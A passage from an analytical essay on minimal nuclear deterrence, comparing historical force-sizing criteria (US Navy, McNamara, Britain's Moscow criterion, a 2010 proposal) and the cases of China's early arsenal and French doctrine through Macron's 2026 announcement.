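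Tan's players are also risk-neutral, so they treat a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. Risk-averse leaders would need a bigger prize, and risk-seeking leaders a smaller one. The prize and the damage must also be measured in the same units, and nobody has a convincing way to compare the end of a hostile regime with the loss of a capital city.

### Four historical answers

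Governments and strategists have still had to specify numbers. Four of the best-known figures count different things, though they look like competing answers to the same question.

#### The US Navy's 232 targets

In a December 1957 report, naval planners under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson argued that deterrence rested on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". According to the National Security Archive, they thought that even ten weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred. By early 1960 the figure in circulation was 232 targets, which some later accounts have misreported as 232 Polaris missiles.

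The Navy needed many more missiles than that, because some of its submarines would always be in port or travelling to or from patrol areas. It estimated that about 45 submarines could cover its list of Soviet and Chinese targets. At 16 missiles each, they would carry 720 missiles, or about three per target if the list was roughly the 232. Burke thought the threat to the industries and command centres on that list would be enough to deter Soviet leaders, because they had worked too hard to industrialise their country to risk losing it. The Air Force's victory over Burke led to a joint war plan that aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets.

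#### McNamara's 400 megatons

McNamara rejected finite deterrence in 1961 but later adopted something much like it. In his 1964 memorandum, he conceded that the question of how much destruction deterrence requires "cannot be answered precisely", but assumed that killing 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. To estimate how many warheads this would take, his staff calculated the effect of one-megaton warheads on Soviet cities, assuming only limited protection from fallout.

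| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Industry destroyed | Deaths per extra warhead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 25 | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 80% | 30,000 |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why planners stopped at around 400 warheads. Planners targeted the big cities first, and beyond about 850 warheads the remaining targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people. But the table shows only where extra warheads stop adding much damage. Soviet leaders might have been deterred by far fewer, or might not have been deterred by any number.

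The criterion itself changed. The State Department's *Editorial Note* cites two former Pentagon analysts, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who put it at killing 20 to 25 per cent of the population and destroying half of industry, and called it a "judgment" by McNamara that the president and Congress accepted. On the 1964 figures, killing 25 per cent of the population takes roughly 330 delivered warheads and killing 20 per cent roughly 220, so lowering the threshold by five percentage points cuts the requirement by a third. The damage estimates varied too. Enthoven and Smith reported that 100 warheads would kill 37 million people, 50 per cent more than in the earlier table.

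The number was also useful inside the Pentagon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons. William Kaufmann, one of his closest aides, later called assured destruction a "white lie" and said its main purpose was to fend off the Air Force, whose commanders had asked for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara bought 1,000. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk quotes, Bundy similarly described that figure as one Congress would find large enough, not one McNamara could show to be necessary.

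McNamara said in his 1967 *Mutual Deterrence* speech that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, over five times the 400 he thought would be enough if they arrived. His 1964 memorandum had estimated that a smaller force of 640 Polaris missiles could by itself attack the 150 Soviet cities that met his criterion. Burke had asked for about the same number, with 16 missiles on each of about 40 submarines.

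#### Britain's Moscow criterion

Britain could not match either number, and for much of the Cold War it planned around a single city. The "Moscow criterion" required the British force to be able to destroy the Soviet capital even if Britain fought alone. Planners reasoned that such a centralised state would not risk losing its seat of government.

Moscow was also the best-defended city in the world. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had placed 64 interceptor missiles around it. Britain could count on having only one Polaris submarine at sea, with 16 missiles. Each missile released three warheads, close enough together for a single nuclear-armed interceptor to threaten all three. McNamara's staff called the number of missiles an attacker must send against a defended target to be sure of destroying it the "entry price". Britain might not have had that many missiles at sea.

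The British answer was Chevaline, a new front end for the Polaris missile. It carried two warheads hardened against the effects of nuclear interceptors, and many decoys to confuse the radars. In the arrival formula, Britain accepted a lower *N* to get a higher *q*. One submarine's load fell from 48 warheads to 32, so the chance of penetration had to rise by more than half before more warheads could be expected to arrive. Governments of both parties kept the programme secret until January 1980, when Francis Pym, the defence secretary, disclosed it to Parliament and put the cost at about £1 billion. Missiles fitted with Chevaline entered service in 1982.

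Almost all of that cost followed from the choice of Moscow as the target. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited Soviet missile defences, and most other Soviet cities had none. In 1978, British officials considered threatening a longer list of other cities instead of Moscow. David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought much less damage than the planners wanted would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, and favoured cheaper cruise missiles. The old Polaris warheads could probably have met a standard like that without Chevaline.

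#### The 311 weapons of 2010

Two scholars at Air Force schools and a serving Air Force colonel made the most precise modern proposal, an arsenal of 311 weapons for the United States. In *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010), Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub explained that they had counted 100 land-based missiles, 192 missiles on eight submarines, and 19 B-2 bombers. They wanted to keep all three kinds of force because variety makes an attacker's task harder, and they did not calculate the total from a required amount of damage. They thought any force of about this size would do more harm than a leader could accept.

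They reckoned that a surprise attack might destroy half of the force, leaving the United States able to strike back more than 150 times. That estimate accounts for weapons lost in the attack, but not for those that later malfunction or fail to get through defences. Their plan also kept four of the eight submarines in port. If a surprise attack destroyed those four, the bombers and every silo, 96 missiles would remain, and at 80 per cent reliability about 77 would work. Against a country without strong defences, that is still far more than Bundy's ten bombs on ten cities. Forsyth and colleagues set the theoretical minimum much lower, at two weapons, one that the enemy might be able to destroy and one that it knows it cannot.

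### The damage criterion decides the number

The figure 232 is the number of targets, 400 is the number of megatons that arrive, and 311 is the number of weapons in the force before an attack. Comparing them directly makes McNamara's criterion look only slightly more demanding than the 2010 proposal. The table below makes several criteria comparable by using two illustrative arrival rates. The 4 per cent rate comes from the first example, and the 40 per cent rate assumes that every weapon survives the first strike.

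| Criterion | Weapons that must arrive | Force needed at 40% | Force needed at 4% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One city (Bundy's "catastrophic blunder") | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Ten cities | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| The US Navy's target list | 232 | 580 | 5,800 |
| McNamara's 400 megatons | 400 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These forces deliver the required number of weapons only on average, so a cautious government would want more. Moving from Bundy's criterion to McNamara's multiplies the required force by 400, compared with ten for moving from excellent protection to very poor protection. A state that needs to destroy one city could manage with a handful of well-hidden weapons, but no poor country could afford McNamara's standard, even with perfect submarines.

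Engineers can estimate how many warheads would arrive and what they would destroy, but the deterring state must make a political judgement about how much destruction would restrain another country's leaders. That amount depends partly on the country under threat. The 1964 memorandum put a quarter of the American population in the country's ten largest cities, against 8 per cent for the Soviet Union, so ten weapons threatened a much larger share of Americans. The amount also depends on what the attacker stands to gain, and French strategists argued that the damage had only to exceed what France was worth to an attacker.

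## Did China's small early arsenal deter the superpowers?

China never said how much damage its weapons had to be able to do. Its leaders wanted a few bombs and left engineers to work out the rest. For years, either superpower could probably have destroyed China's force, but neither attacked. That makes China an obvious test case for minimal deterrence, but the outcome is hard to interpret because its enemies had other reasons to hold back.

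### What China could reach

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, on a tower in the Xinjiang desert. It dropped a bomb from an aircraft seven months later, and in October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead. The ranges and dates below come from Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013).

| Weapon | Year | Range (km) | Main targets within reach | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
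| H-6 bomber | 1965 | 5,760 | Soviet Far East, Japan | Slow and easy to shoot down |
| DF-2A missile | 1966 | 1,250 | US bases in Japan and South Korea, a few Soviet Far Eastern cities | Crews had to launch within hours of fuelling |
| DF-3 missile | 1971 | 2,650 | US bases in the Philippines, more of the Soviet Union | At least four hours to prepare at first |
| DF-5 missile | 1981 | 12,000 | Moscow, part of the continental United States | Fixed silos, slow fuelling |
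| DF-4 missile | 1983 | 4,750 | Deeper into the Soviet Union | Hard to move |
| DF-31A missile | 2007 | 11,200 | Continental United States | Confined to roads |

For about seventeen years after its first nuclear test, China had no missile that could reach the continental United States, and none could reach all of it until a longer-range DF-5 first flew in 1993. American intelligence counted only two DF-5s in 1984. *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, by Fravel and Medeiros, puts the number at four in the early 1990s and twenty by the middle or end of the decade. China's only missile submarine of the period never went on patrol.

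Missile counts overstate the strength of China's early force. China kept its warheads at bases separate from the missiles, and crews had to fit them at the launch site. It relied on spotting an enemy's preparations early enough to arm the missiles. It had no system for detecting incoming missiles, and a first strike could have knocked out the radio links that carried its orders.

The crews were not ready either. They did not launch a missile without help from outside technicians until March 1977. Wu describes a yearly "hibernation period" that persisted into the early 1980s, in which the force could not operate its missiles for six months after experienced soldiers left the service. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao began in 1966, the missile force's first commander was appointed in secret, did not know he had the job, and was denounced 43 days later.

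### Mao's few bombs

Mao Zedong called nuclear weapons "paper tigers", but he wanted China to have them. In 1950, during the Korean War, he wrote that if the United States used atomic bombs, China could only let it, because it had none of its own. In 1956 he said China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. He did not think it needed many, and soon after the first test he told the American journalist Edgar Snow, "To have a few is just fine." According to Richard Nixon's memoirs, Mao also told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. This account is third-hand, but it is close to Bundy's view that losing one city would be a catastrophe.

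Mao's successors said much the same. In 1983 Deng Xiaoping told the Canadian prime minister that if the superpowers tried to destroy China, they would "also suffer some retaliation". Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that China needed the "minimum means" of striking back. None of them explained how many weapons had to survive, or why so few would be enough.

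On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. This ruled out threatening to use them against an invading army that was winning, the threat other weak states have found most useful. China planned to meet an invasion with "people's war", a long struggle fought by a huge population across a huge country. Its nuclear weapons were meant only to prevent nuclear attack and nuclear blackmail.

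A promise not to use nuclear weapons first is easy to make, and the Soviet Union made one in 1982 while planning to break it. Fravel and Medeiros find better evidence of China's intentions in its military textbooks, which describe only one kind of nuclear campaign, a counterstrike after the enemy has used nuclear weapons. By the late 2000s, however, Chinese officers were debating whether the promise would still apply if an enemy destroyed their nuclear missiles with accurate conventional ones.

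### Choice or poverty?

In *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, Jeffrey Lewis argues that Chinese officials took a "restrained view" of what nuclear weapons were for. They wanted enough to deter an attack, but not so many that they might lose control of them. In a passage that Fravel and Medeiros quote, he infers from China's decisions about its forces a widespread belief that "deterrence is achieved early and with a small number of forces".

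Fravel and Medeiros object that Lewis infers Chinese leaders' beliefs from the size of the arsenal those beliefs are supposed to explain. They start from what the leaders said and wrote, and reach a similar conclusion about what the leaders believed. They also attribute the arsenal's small size to the armed forces, which were in no condition to argue for anything bigger. The army's main research academy had 1,000 staff before the Cultural Revolution and had lost 70 per cent of its posts by 1969. The missile force did not open an office to study strategy until 1978. Officers could not question Mao's ideas, and many could not tell their families what they did.

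They call the Chinese approach assured retaliation and reject the label of minimum deterrence, which they associate with attacking only cities and with a fixed number of weapons. Chinese texts also list military targets. Minimal deterrence in its broader sense still describes Mao's and Deng's aims well enough, though whether China could actually retaliate is a separate question.

The rival explanation is that China was poor and its factories were in chaos, so it built what it could and its leaders presented the small arsenal as a choice. There is good evidence for this. Nie thought the DF-2 was good for training troops and would at least "embolden ourselves". Wu reports that the plant making a key guidance component for the DF-5 turned out seven between 1971 and 1977, then five in the first half of 1978, after the Cultural Revolution had ended. China had only a handful of intercontinental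 missiles because it had trouble building them, not because it had chosen to stop there.

Poverty is a weaker explanation for the shortage of DF-3s. China had finished developing the missile by 1971 and could have mass-produced it. It spent between 4 and 8 per cent of its national income on defence from 1960 to 1980. By the mid-1980s it had also developed a neutron bomb, a small weapon that would have been useful against Soviet tanks, but never deployed it. Fravel and Medeiros take this as evidence of restraint. They may overstate that restraint, because on the figures Wu cites, the number of DF-3s rose from about 25 in the mid-1970s to 110 a decade later.

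Technical weakness probably kept China's nuclear arsenal small in the 1960s and 1970s, and its leaders' beliefs kept it small after that limit had gone. The best evidence for the role of beliefs comes from the years when China was getting richer. Between the mid-1990s and about 2008, its stock of conventional missiles grew from a few hundred to perhaps 1,500, while its nuclear force grew slowly. Wu estimated that China had enough fissile material for 450 to 640 warheads but had only about 240.

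### The attack that Washington decided against

The United States considered destroying the Chinese nuclear programme before China had built a weapon. In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. American officials also considered air strikes, sabotage and a raid by Nationalist Chinese troops from Taiwan.

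Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against attacking China's nuclear plants. He expected a few Chinese bombs to make little difference to the balance of power, since American superiority would keep China cautious. He thought an unprovoked raid would harm the United States politically and delay the Chinese program by a few years at best, and the Americans could not be sure they had found all the important plants.

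On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers, Bundy among them, decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack the country without provocation, though they left open the possibility of striking if a war started for some other reason. Bundy then sounded out the Soviet ambassador, who treated a Chinese bomb as something both superpowers would have to accept. Johnson was also a few weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of restraint.

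China had no nuclear weapons yet when the United States decided not to attack its nuclear facilities, so they could not have influenced the decision. Washington held back because it feared a wider war in Asia, lacked Soviet support, expected little gain and was unsure of the targets. The doubt about targets was justified, because American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and the fallout showed that it used enriched uranium. A raid on the suspected plutonium reactor would not have stopped the test.

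The United States did not attack China even when China had no bombs, so the absence of an attack once China had twenty-five missiles is weak evidence that the missiles deterred the United States.

### The Soviet threats of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri river, on their shared border. That summer Moscow began to hint at a nuclear strike. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had urged the Politburo to use nuclear weapons without restriction and get rid of the Chinese threat for good. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. American intelligence then noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, a possible sign that crews were preparing for an attack. *Pravda* warned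 that a war with China would involve modern weapons, and a journalist with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike.

The Chinese leadership took the threat seriously. Most of its members left Beijing, and on 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put the armed forces, including the missile force, on alert. As of 2013, when Wu was writing, this was the only time China had put its nuclear weapons on alert. He puts the arsenal at two H-6 bombers and a small number of DF-2 and DF-2A missiles.

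Soviet leaders do not seem to have feared China's nuclear weapons. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence officer, recalled that Moscow was not afraid of them in this period. Shevchenko reported that in a 1970 conversation, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov said he thought a large nuclear attack on China would inevitably mean world war and a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, seems to have taken a similar view. When he met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September 1969, he said that China would resist "to the end" and did not mention nuclear retaliation.

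This evidence is thin, consisting largely of one defector's memoir and one retired officer's recollection, and either man could have been wrong about what worried the Politburo. A DF-2A might have destroyed a city in the Soviet Far East, and some Soviet leaders may have thought about that more than they admitted. But China's size and its capacity for a long land war explain Soviet restraint better than a few missiles that took hours to fuel. Moscow was also worried enough about the American reaction to ask about it.

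The weapons may have made China less safe, since they were among the targets Moscow was talking about attacking. They also did not stop the Soviet Union from using nuclear threats for political ends, which Mao had built them to prevent. China agreed to border talks, which opened in Beijing three days after Lin's order. Wu draws on work by Lyle Goldstein, a political scientist who concluded from the crisis that a very unequal nuclear balance tempts the stronger side to attack. By Bundy's reasoning, one vulnerable city should have been enough to rule out such an attack. But Soviet leaders could still consider one if they thought the chance of retaliation was close to zero, which was a reasonable estimate in 1969.

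### How much doubt was enough?

Wu's central idea is "first-strike uncertainty", the probability that a state which strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. He thinks Lieber and Press wrongly assume that American intelligence on China is perfect. He also disagrees with the political scientist Avery Goldstein, who thought that the attacker's uncertainty could deter even if China's forces were weak. Wu concludes from the events of 1969 that a little uncertainty is not enough. To find out how much is enough, he looked for when each government began to believe that China could retaliate.

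Wu concludes that China began to deter the superpowers in the mid-1970s. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, told colleagues that the United States had some ability to disarm China. By 1974 an American intelligence estimate credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". A Soviet expert later said that a substantial Chinese force had appeared that same year. Between those years, China had deployed about 25 DF-3 missiles. They needed convoys of fuel trucks and hours of preparation, but crews could move and hide them. Wu places the threshold for deterrence at having missiles that can reach the enemy's homeland or bases, with some mobility and concealment.

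If Wu is right, China may have had a deterrent for ten years before its own leaders believed in it. The superpowers could find evidence of deployed missiles but had much more trouble finding out whether the crews could fire them, so they assumed the worst. Zhou, however, warned that the missile force could become an "empty shell". In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, listed nuclear weapons as one of China's two military weak points, along with the air force. Chinese leaders gained confidence only in 1984, when the missile force began regular combat duty with crews that could launch on their own.

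Analysts stopped ruling out retaliation at 25, but nobody knows whether that number would have deterred a leader who really wanted to attack. Wu's evidence for what the two governments believed is one American document and one Soviet officer's later judgement. By then the United States also had little reason to attack China, which it was courting as a partner against Moscow.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test whether China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984, and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. A seminar summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019) attributes this to China's faith in the taboo against using nuclear weapons and its habit of putting political control ahead of survivability. Storing warheads apart from their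 missiles reduces the risk of an accidental launch but makes it harder to retaliate in time.

A force can fail Wu's test and still worry an attacker, as the arrival formula shows. Suppose an attacker knows where all twenty DF-5 silos are and has a 97 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one missile survives. At 99 per cent per silo, that chance falls to 18 per cent, or to 4 per cent if China has only the four DF-5s of the early 1990s. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from Wu's model. McNamara's planners would have called an 18 per cent chance of retaliation a failure, but Bundy would have expected it to stop any sane president.

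Wu concludes that China's own standard for deterrence is very low. The model supports this as a description of Chinese planning, since China accepted these odds for decades when it could have improved them by putting its missiles on alert. The model can't show that the odds deterred anyone. China had no guaranteed second strike, so if its nuclear weapons did restrain the superpowers in these years, they did so because an attacker couldn't be sure of destroying them all.

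### Why China is building more

In 2013 Wu listed four ways to guarantee retaliation: a large number of weapons, quiet submarines that are always at sea, silo missiles ready to fire on warning, and mobile missiles that never stop moving. China had none of them. It has since moved towards at least three. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads in January 2025 to about 620 a year later. They cite a US Defense Department assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, and they count more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles in China than in either Russia or the United States. China is also developing an early-warning system. A Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads, and a few mobile missile units may now have warheads fitted to their missiles during peacetime exercises.

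Most specialists did not expect this. In 2010 Fravel and Medeiros saw little evidence of plans for more than 500 warheads. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *China's Nuclear Arms Posture Examined in New Book*, Lewis thought China was more likely to look for cheaper countermeasures, such as anti-satellite weapons. In 2015 the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* forecast a modest expansion. But the article behind that forecast, Cunningham and Fravel's *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), warned that American capabilities might push China either to build a bigger force or to adopt a riskier posture such as launch on warning.

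Fear of those capabilities is the leading explanation. Fravel and Medeiros describe Chinese strategists' worry that American sensors could find the missiles, accurate conventional weapons could destroy most of them, and missile defences could stop the rest. That would let the United States disarm China without using a nuclear weapon. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, also reads the modernisation as mainly an effort to make the force more survivable. The United States has long avoided saying whether it accepts that China can retaliate against it, and Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who took the silence as a sign that something was "seriously wrong in the relationship".

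Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that China wants a secure second strike so that the United States cannot coerce it in a crisis over Taiwan. But a force that protects China from nuclear threats would also make it safer for China to attack Taiwan with conventional weapons, and the United States cannot tell from the missiles whether China wants them for protection or to make such an attack safer.

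Other explanations concern China itself. The country can now afford a large arsenal, its armed forces have more say in nuclear policy than they did under Mao, and its leaders may want weapons that match its status. Money alone doesn't explain the timing, since China was already rich enough to build faster in 2010. The present force also doesn't look like a bid for superiority, as the stockpile is still about a sixth of the American one.

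China's growing arsenal need not mean that its leaders have given up Mao's and Deng's idea of deterrence. Deng said in 1981 that China would have more weapons if its opponents had more. If the United States can destroy or intercept a larger share of the force, China needs more warheads for the same few to get through. The silos are a sharper break, because China had protected its missiles for decades by hiding them, and private researchers found the new silo fields in commercial satellite pictures in 2021. Fixed silos that everyone can see make sense if many of them are empty decoys, or if China intends to launch on warning of an attack. To launch on warning, its leaders would have to keep warheads on missiles that crews could fire within minutes, and so give up some of the political control they had always put first.

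## How did France justify a small force against any adversary?

French strategists tried to work out how much damage a small force must be able to do, which Mao and Deng had left vague. They called their approach deterrence of the strong by the weak (*du faible au fort*). A middle-sized country can't defeat or disarm a superpower, they reasoned, but it can do an attacker more damage than the attack is worth. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and put its first nuclear bombers on alert in 1964.

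President Charles de Gaulle defended the force at a press conference that July. He admitted that France would never have as many megatons as the Americans or the Russians. But he argued that a people, like a man, can die only once, so the ratio stopped mattering once France could mortally wound an aggressor, was determined to do it, and had convinced the aggressor of this. Time complained, before the force was operational, that Gaullists had never been very precise about how it would dissuade anyone, or from what. General Pierre Gallois gave the best-known answer to how much force France needed, and General Charles Ailleret gave the best-known answer to whom it should be able to hit.

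### What France was worth to an attacker

Gallois, an air force officer who had worked on nuclear planning at NATO's military headquarters, published *Stratégie de l'âge nucléaire* in 1960. His theory, which he called proportional deterrence, held that the damage a country threatens need only exceed that country's value to the attacker. He started from the value of France, whereas McNamara's planners later set their requirement by asking how much of the Soviet Union they had to destroy.

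Suppose Soviet leaders value their own country at 100 units and control of France at 10, and each French warhead that gets through does 2 units of damage. Five warheads would cancel the gain, and six would turn the attack into a loss. If 40 per cent of French weapons would get through, France needs 15 to deliver six on average. A country worth 40 units to the attacker would need to deliver 21 warheads, which requires about 53 weapons, because the attacker would gain more by controlling it.

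This assumes that France is certain to fire. If Soviet leaders put the chance at one in four, the expected loss from six arrivals is only 3 units, and France needs 21 arrivals to deter them. Gallois thought no sane attacker would risk retaliation by a country fighting for its life. His critics focused mainly on this point.

The value of France is also hard to estimate. A Soviet army that reached the Rhine would have been fighting for all of Western Europe, and French ports and airfields might have decided whether it could keep the rest, which makes France harder to protect than the example implies. But a Soviet Union that had lost several cities to France would still have faced an undamaged United States, which makes France easier to protect.

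Gallois argued that because nuclear war could destroy a country, no government would risk it to defend another, so every state that wanted protection had to provide its own. De Gaulle raised the same doubt with Kennedy in 1961, when he asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris.

### Ailleret's defence in all directions

Ailleret had run the first French nuclear test and was chief of staff of the armed forces. A Spanish article, *Un ultimo aspecto de la estrategia francesa*, ranks him third in French defence policy, after de Gaulle and the armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer. In December 1967 he published "Défense 'dirigée' ou défense 'tous azimuts'" in the *Revue de défense nationale*. An azimuth is a compass bearing, and the title contrasts a defence directed at one enemy with a defence ready to face in any direction.

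A directed defence assumes that a country knows its enemy in advance and can plan with allies who share that enemy. Ailleret thought France could not know its enemy in advance, because missiles take many years to develop and then stay in service for decades, and nobody could say which states would threaten France at the end of that time. He also worried that in a war that began elsewhere, a great power might want to use French territory or stop its opponent from using it. An alliance settled in advance could pull France into such a war, and staying neutral would not keep France out unless it could punish an intruder.

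He therefore named no enemy and asked for a force that could strike any adversary, with a significant number of ballistic missiles that had megaton warheads and worldwide range. France was to build as large a force as its resources allowed and control it alone. The force might keep France out of a major war. If not, France would at least enter it on better terms. The force could also let France decide its own course in a crisis.

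Ailleret did not propose aiming missiles at the United States, though many foreign readers concluded that France meant to. But a force that can fire in every direction has to be able to reach America, and his argument put the United States and the Soviet Union formally on the same footing. De Gaulle had made a similar argument in November 1959, when he told officers that since someone could destroy France from any point on earth, the French force had to be able to act anywhere on earth. He endorsed the phrase "tous azimuts" in January 1968.

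France never built the missiles Ailleret proposed. When the article appeared, it had about sixty Mirage IV bombers, each designed to carry one atomic bomb, and they needed refuelling in the air to reach much of the western Soviet Union. Ailleret died in an air crash in March 1968, and France did not test a hydrogen bomb until that August. The strikes and riots of May and a currency crisis in the autumn squeezed the defence budget. The 18 land-based missiles that France put into silos in Provence from 1971 had a range of roughly 3,000 kilometres, which was enough to reach the western Soviet Union but far too short for the United States or most of China.

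Missile submarines came closest to what he wanted. The first, *Le Redoutable*, began its first patrol in January 1972. Its missiles had about the same range as those in the silos, but because a submarine can move, it could in principle threaten almost any coast. But France kept its submarines within range of Soviet targets.

### Fourquet turns back to the east

General Michel Fourquet, Ailleret's successor, set out a different plan in a lecture in March 1969, seven months after Soviet tanks had entered Prague. The *Revue de défense nationale* printed it that May. Fourquet expected the enemy to come from the east and French forces to fight it in close coordination with their allies. French troops would first find out how serious the attack was. If it continued, France would use short-range nuclear weapons against the advancing army to warn that it would next strike the Soviet Union itself.

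De Gaulle was still president and had not abandoned independence. Fourquet dropped the claim that France had no particular enemy, but he still reserved the decision to fire for the French president. Ailleret's article had treated these two positions as one.

France had never planned to fight as independently of its allies as Ailleret's article suggested. De Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command in 1966 but kept France in the alliance. In August 1967, four months before his article came out, Ailleret signed an agreement with NATO's supreme commander, General Lyman Lemnitzer, on how French troops might fight beside NATO's in Germany. The Mirage IVs refuelled from twelve tanker aircraft that France had bought from the United States. In the records of the Assemblée nationale, Messmer listed respect for international commitments as a priority, second to the integrity of French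 territory and national independence.

A French president could therefore decide to use nuclear weapons without asking anyone, as France claimed. But the French force covered only one adversary, the Soviet Union, which would have had to fight the American army in Germany before reaching France. This makes France a weak test of minimal deterrence. Moscow never attacked France, but the American army also gave it reason not to attack Belgium, which had no nuclear weapons of its own.

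### McNamara's charge and Aron's doubt

McNamara called small national forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent" in the same 1962 speech in which he proposed sparing Soviet cities. He argued that if a great power thought such a force might be used, it would have a reason to destroy the force first. Using the force against the great power's cities would be suicide, and using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. He soon explained that he had not meant Britain, which planned its bombers' targets jointly with the Americans, so France was the obvious target of his criticism.

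He was right about the force France was then building. Its bombers would be based at a few known airfields, and the survival rate in the arrival formula might have been close to zero in a surprise attack. France responded by putting missiles in silos and then on submarines, and by the mid-1970s the criticism that its force was vulnerable was much weaker. The criticism of its cost remained stronger, because France paid for its own warheads, missiles and submarines while Britain bought its missiles from the United States.

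McNamara's other two complaints, that the force was dangerous and that it lacked credibility, are hard to reconcile. He thought it dangerous partly because a lone French strike on Soviet cities would ruin his plan to hold those cities hostage during a war. But the force could ruin that plan only if France might use it, and if Soviet leaders also thought France might, the force had some credibility. General André Beaufre, another French strategist, argued that France's independence made the whole alliance harder to attack, because an attacker facing several independent centres of decision has to guess right about all of them. NATO's members accepted a version of this argument in their Ottawa declaration of June 1974, which said that the British and French forces contributed to the alliance's overall deterrent.

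Raymond Aron, a sociologist and newspaper columnist, was the most serious French critic. He did not oppose a French bomb on principle, but in *Le Grand Débat* (1963) he objected that Gallois treated retaliation as automatic. If deterrence failed, a French president would have to decide whether to fire, knowing that France might kill some millions of Russians but could no longer save anything, and that the Soviet reply would end France as a country. Soviet leaders could follow the same reasoning and might conclude that the president would give way.

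Gallois doubted that an American president would risk New York for Paris, but it isn't obvious that a French president would risk Paris for Strasbourg either. Gaullists answered that a nation's own survival is a different kind of stake from an ally's, and that an attacker would risk losing its own cities if it wrongly assumed the president would back down. De Gaulle reportedly said that people do not lightly attack someone who can kill 80 million Russians, even if they could kill 800 million Frenchmen, supposing there were that many.

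That reply works badly against anything smaller than a nuclear attack or an invasion aimed at Paris. If a Soviet thrust had stopped in Bavaria, or Moscow had backed a demand with troops on the border, France would have had a great deal to lose by firing. Once France's submarines were at sea, Soviet officials could doubt only its will to retaliate, whereas in 1969 they could discount Chinese retaliation because they doubted that China was able to carry it out.

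### One warning and 300 warheads

Fourquet's short-range weapons gave the president an option besides surrender and suicide. Before destroying any cities, he could order a single limited strike to show that he was willing to use nuclear weapons. The early version was unconvincing because the Pluton missile, which entered service in 1974, flew only about 120 kilometres. From French soil it could hit little beyond West Germany, the ally it was supposed to help protect. It also looked like a weapon for winning battles rather than giving a warning. Under President François Mitterrand, France renamed such weapons "pre-strategic" in the 1980s, and it scrapped the last of its short-range missiles in the 1990s. Aircraft carrying a cruise missile can now deliver the warning.

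In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) kept this option, describing it as a "single and non-renewable" nuclear warning. It would signal to the enemy that the conflict had changed in nature and give deterrence one last chance to work. France refuses to repeat the warning because a series of small strikes would turn into the nuclear battle it rejects, which a state with a few hundred warheads would lose to one with thousands. The warning makes the threat more believable, since a president who would never begin by striking Moscow might order one strike on a military target. But if the enemy ignores it, the president is back in the position Aron described, and the enemy may have fired a warning of its own.

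France sizes its force by strict sufficiency, keeping no more weapons than it needs to inflict unacceptable damage. Under this rule the arsenal shrank for a generation, from over 540 warheads when Mitterrand began the cuts to about 290, according to *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. President Jacques Chirac closed the missile silos in Provence and the plants that made material for bombs. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy promised to stay below 300 warheads. His successor, François Hollande, repeated the promise and in 2015 disclosed the arsenal's main components: three sets of 16 submarine missiles and 54 air-launched cruise missiles.

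None of these presidents published a calculation that led to 300 warheads. Sarkozy presented the number as half the Cold War maximum. Like McNamara's 1,000 missiles, it was a figure a government could defend in public. Over time, people began to treat this ceiling as if it were the principle.

### More warheads, and no published total

On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, Macron announced that he had ordered the first increase in the number of French warheads since 1992 and that France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal. He gave four reasons: improving defences among France's competitors, the rise of regional powers, the possibility that adversaries would coordinate, and the spread of nuclear weapons. He mentioned Russian and Chinese defences and the American Golden Dome project.

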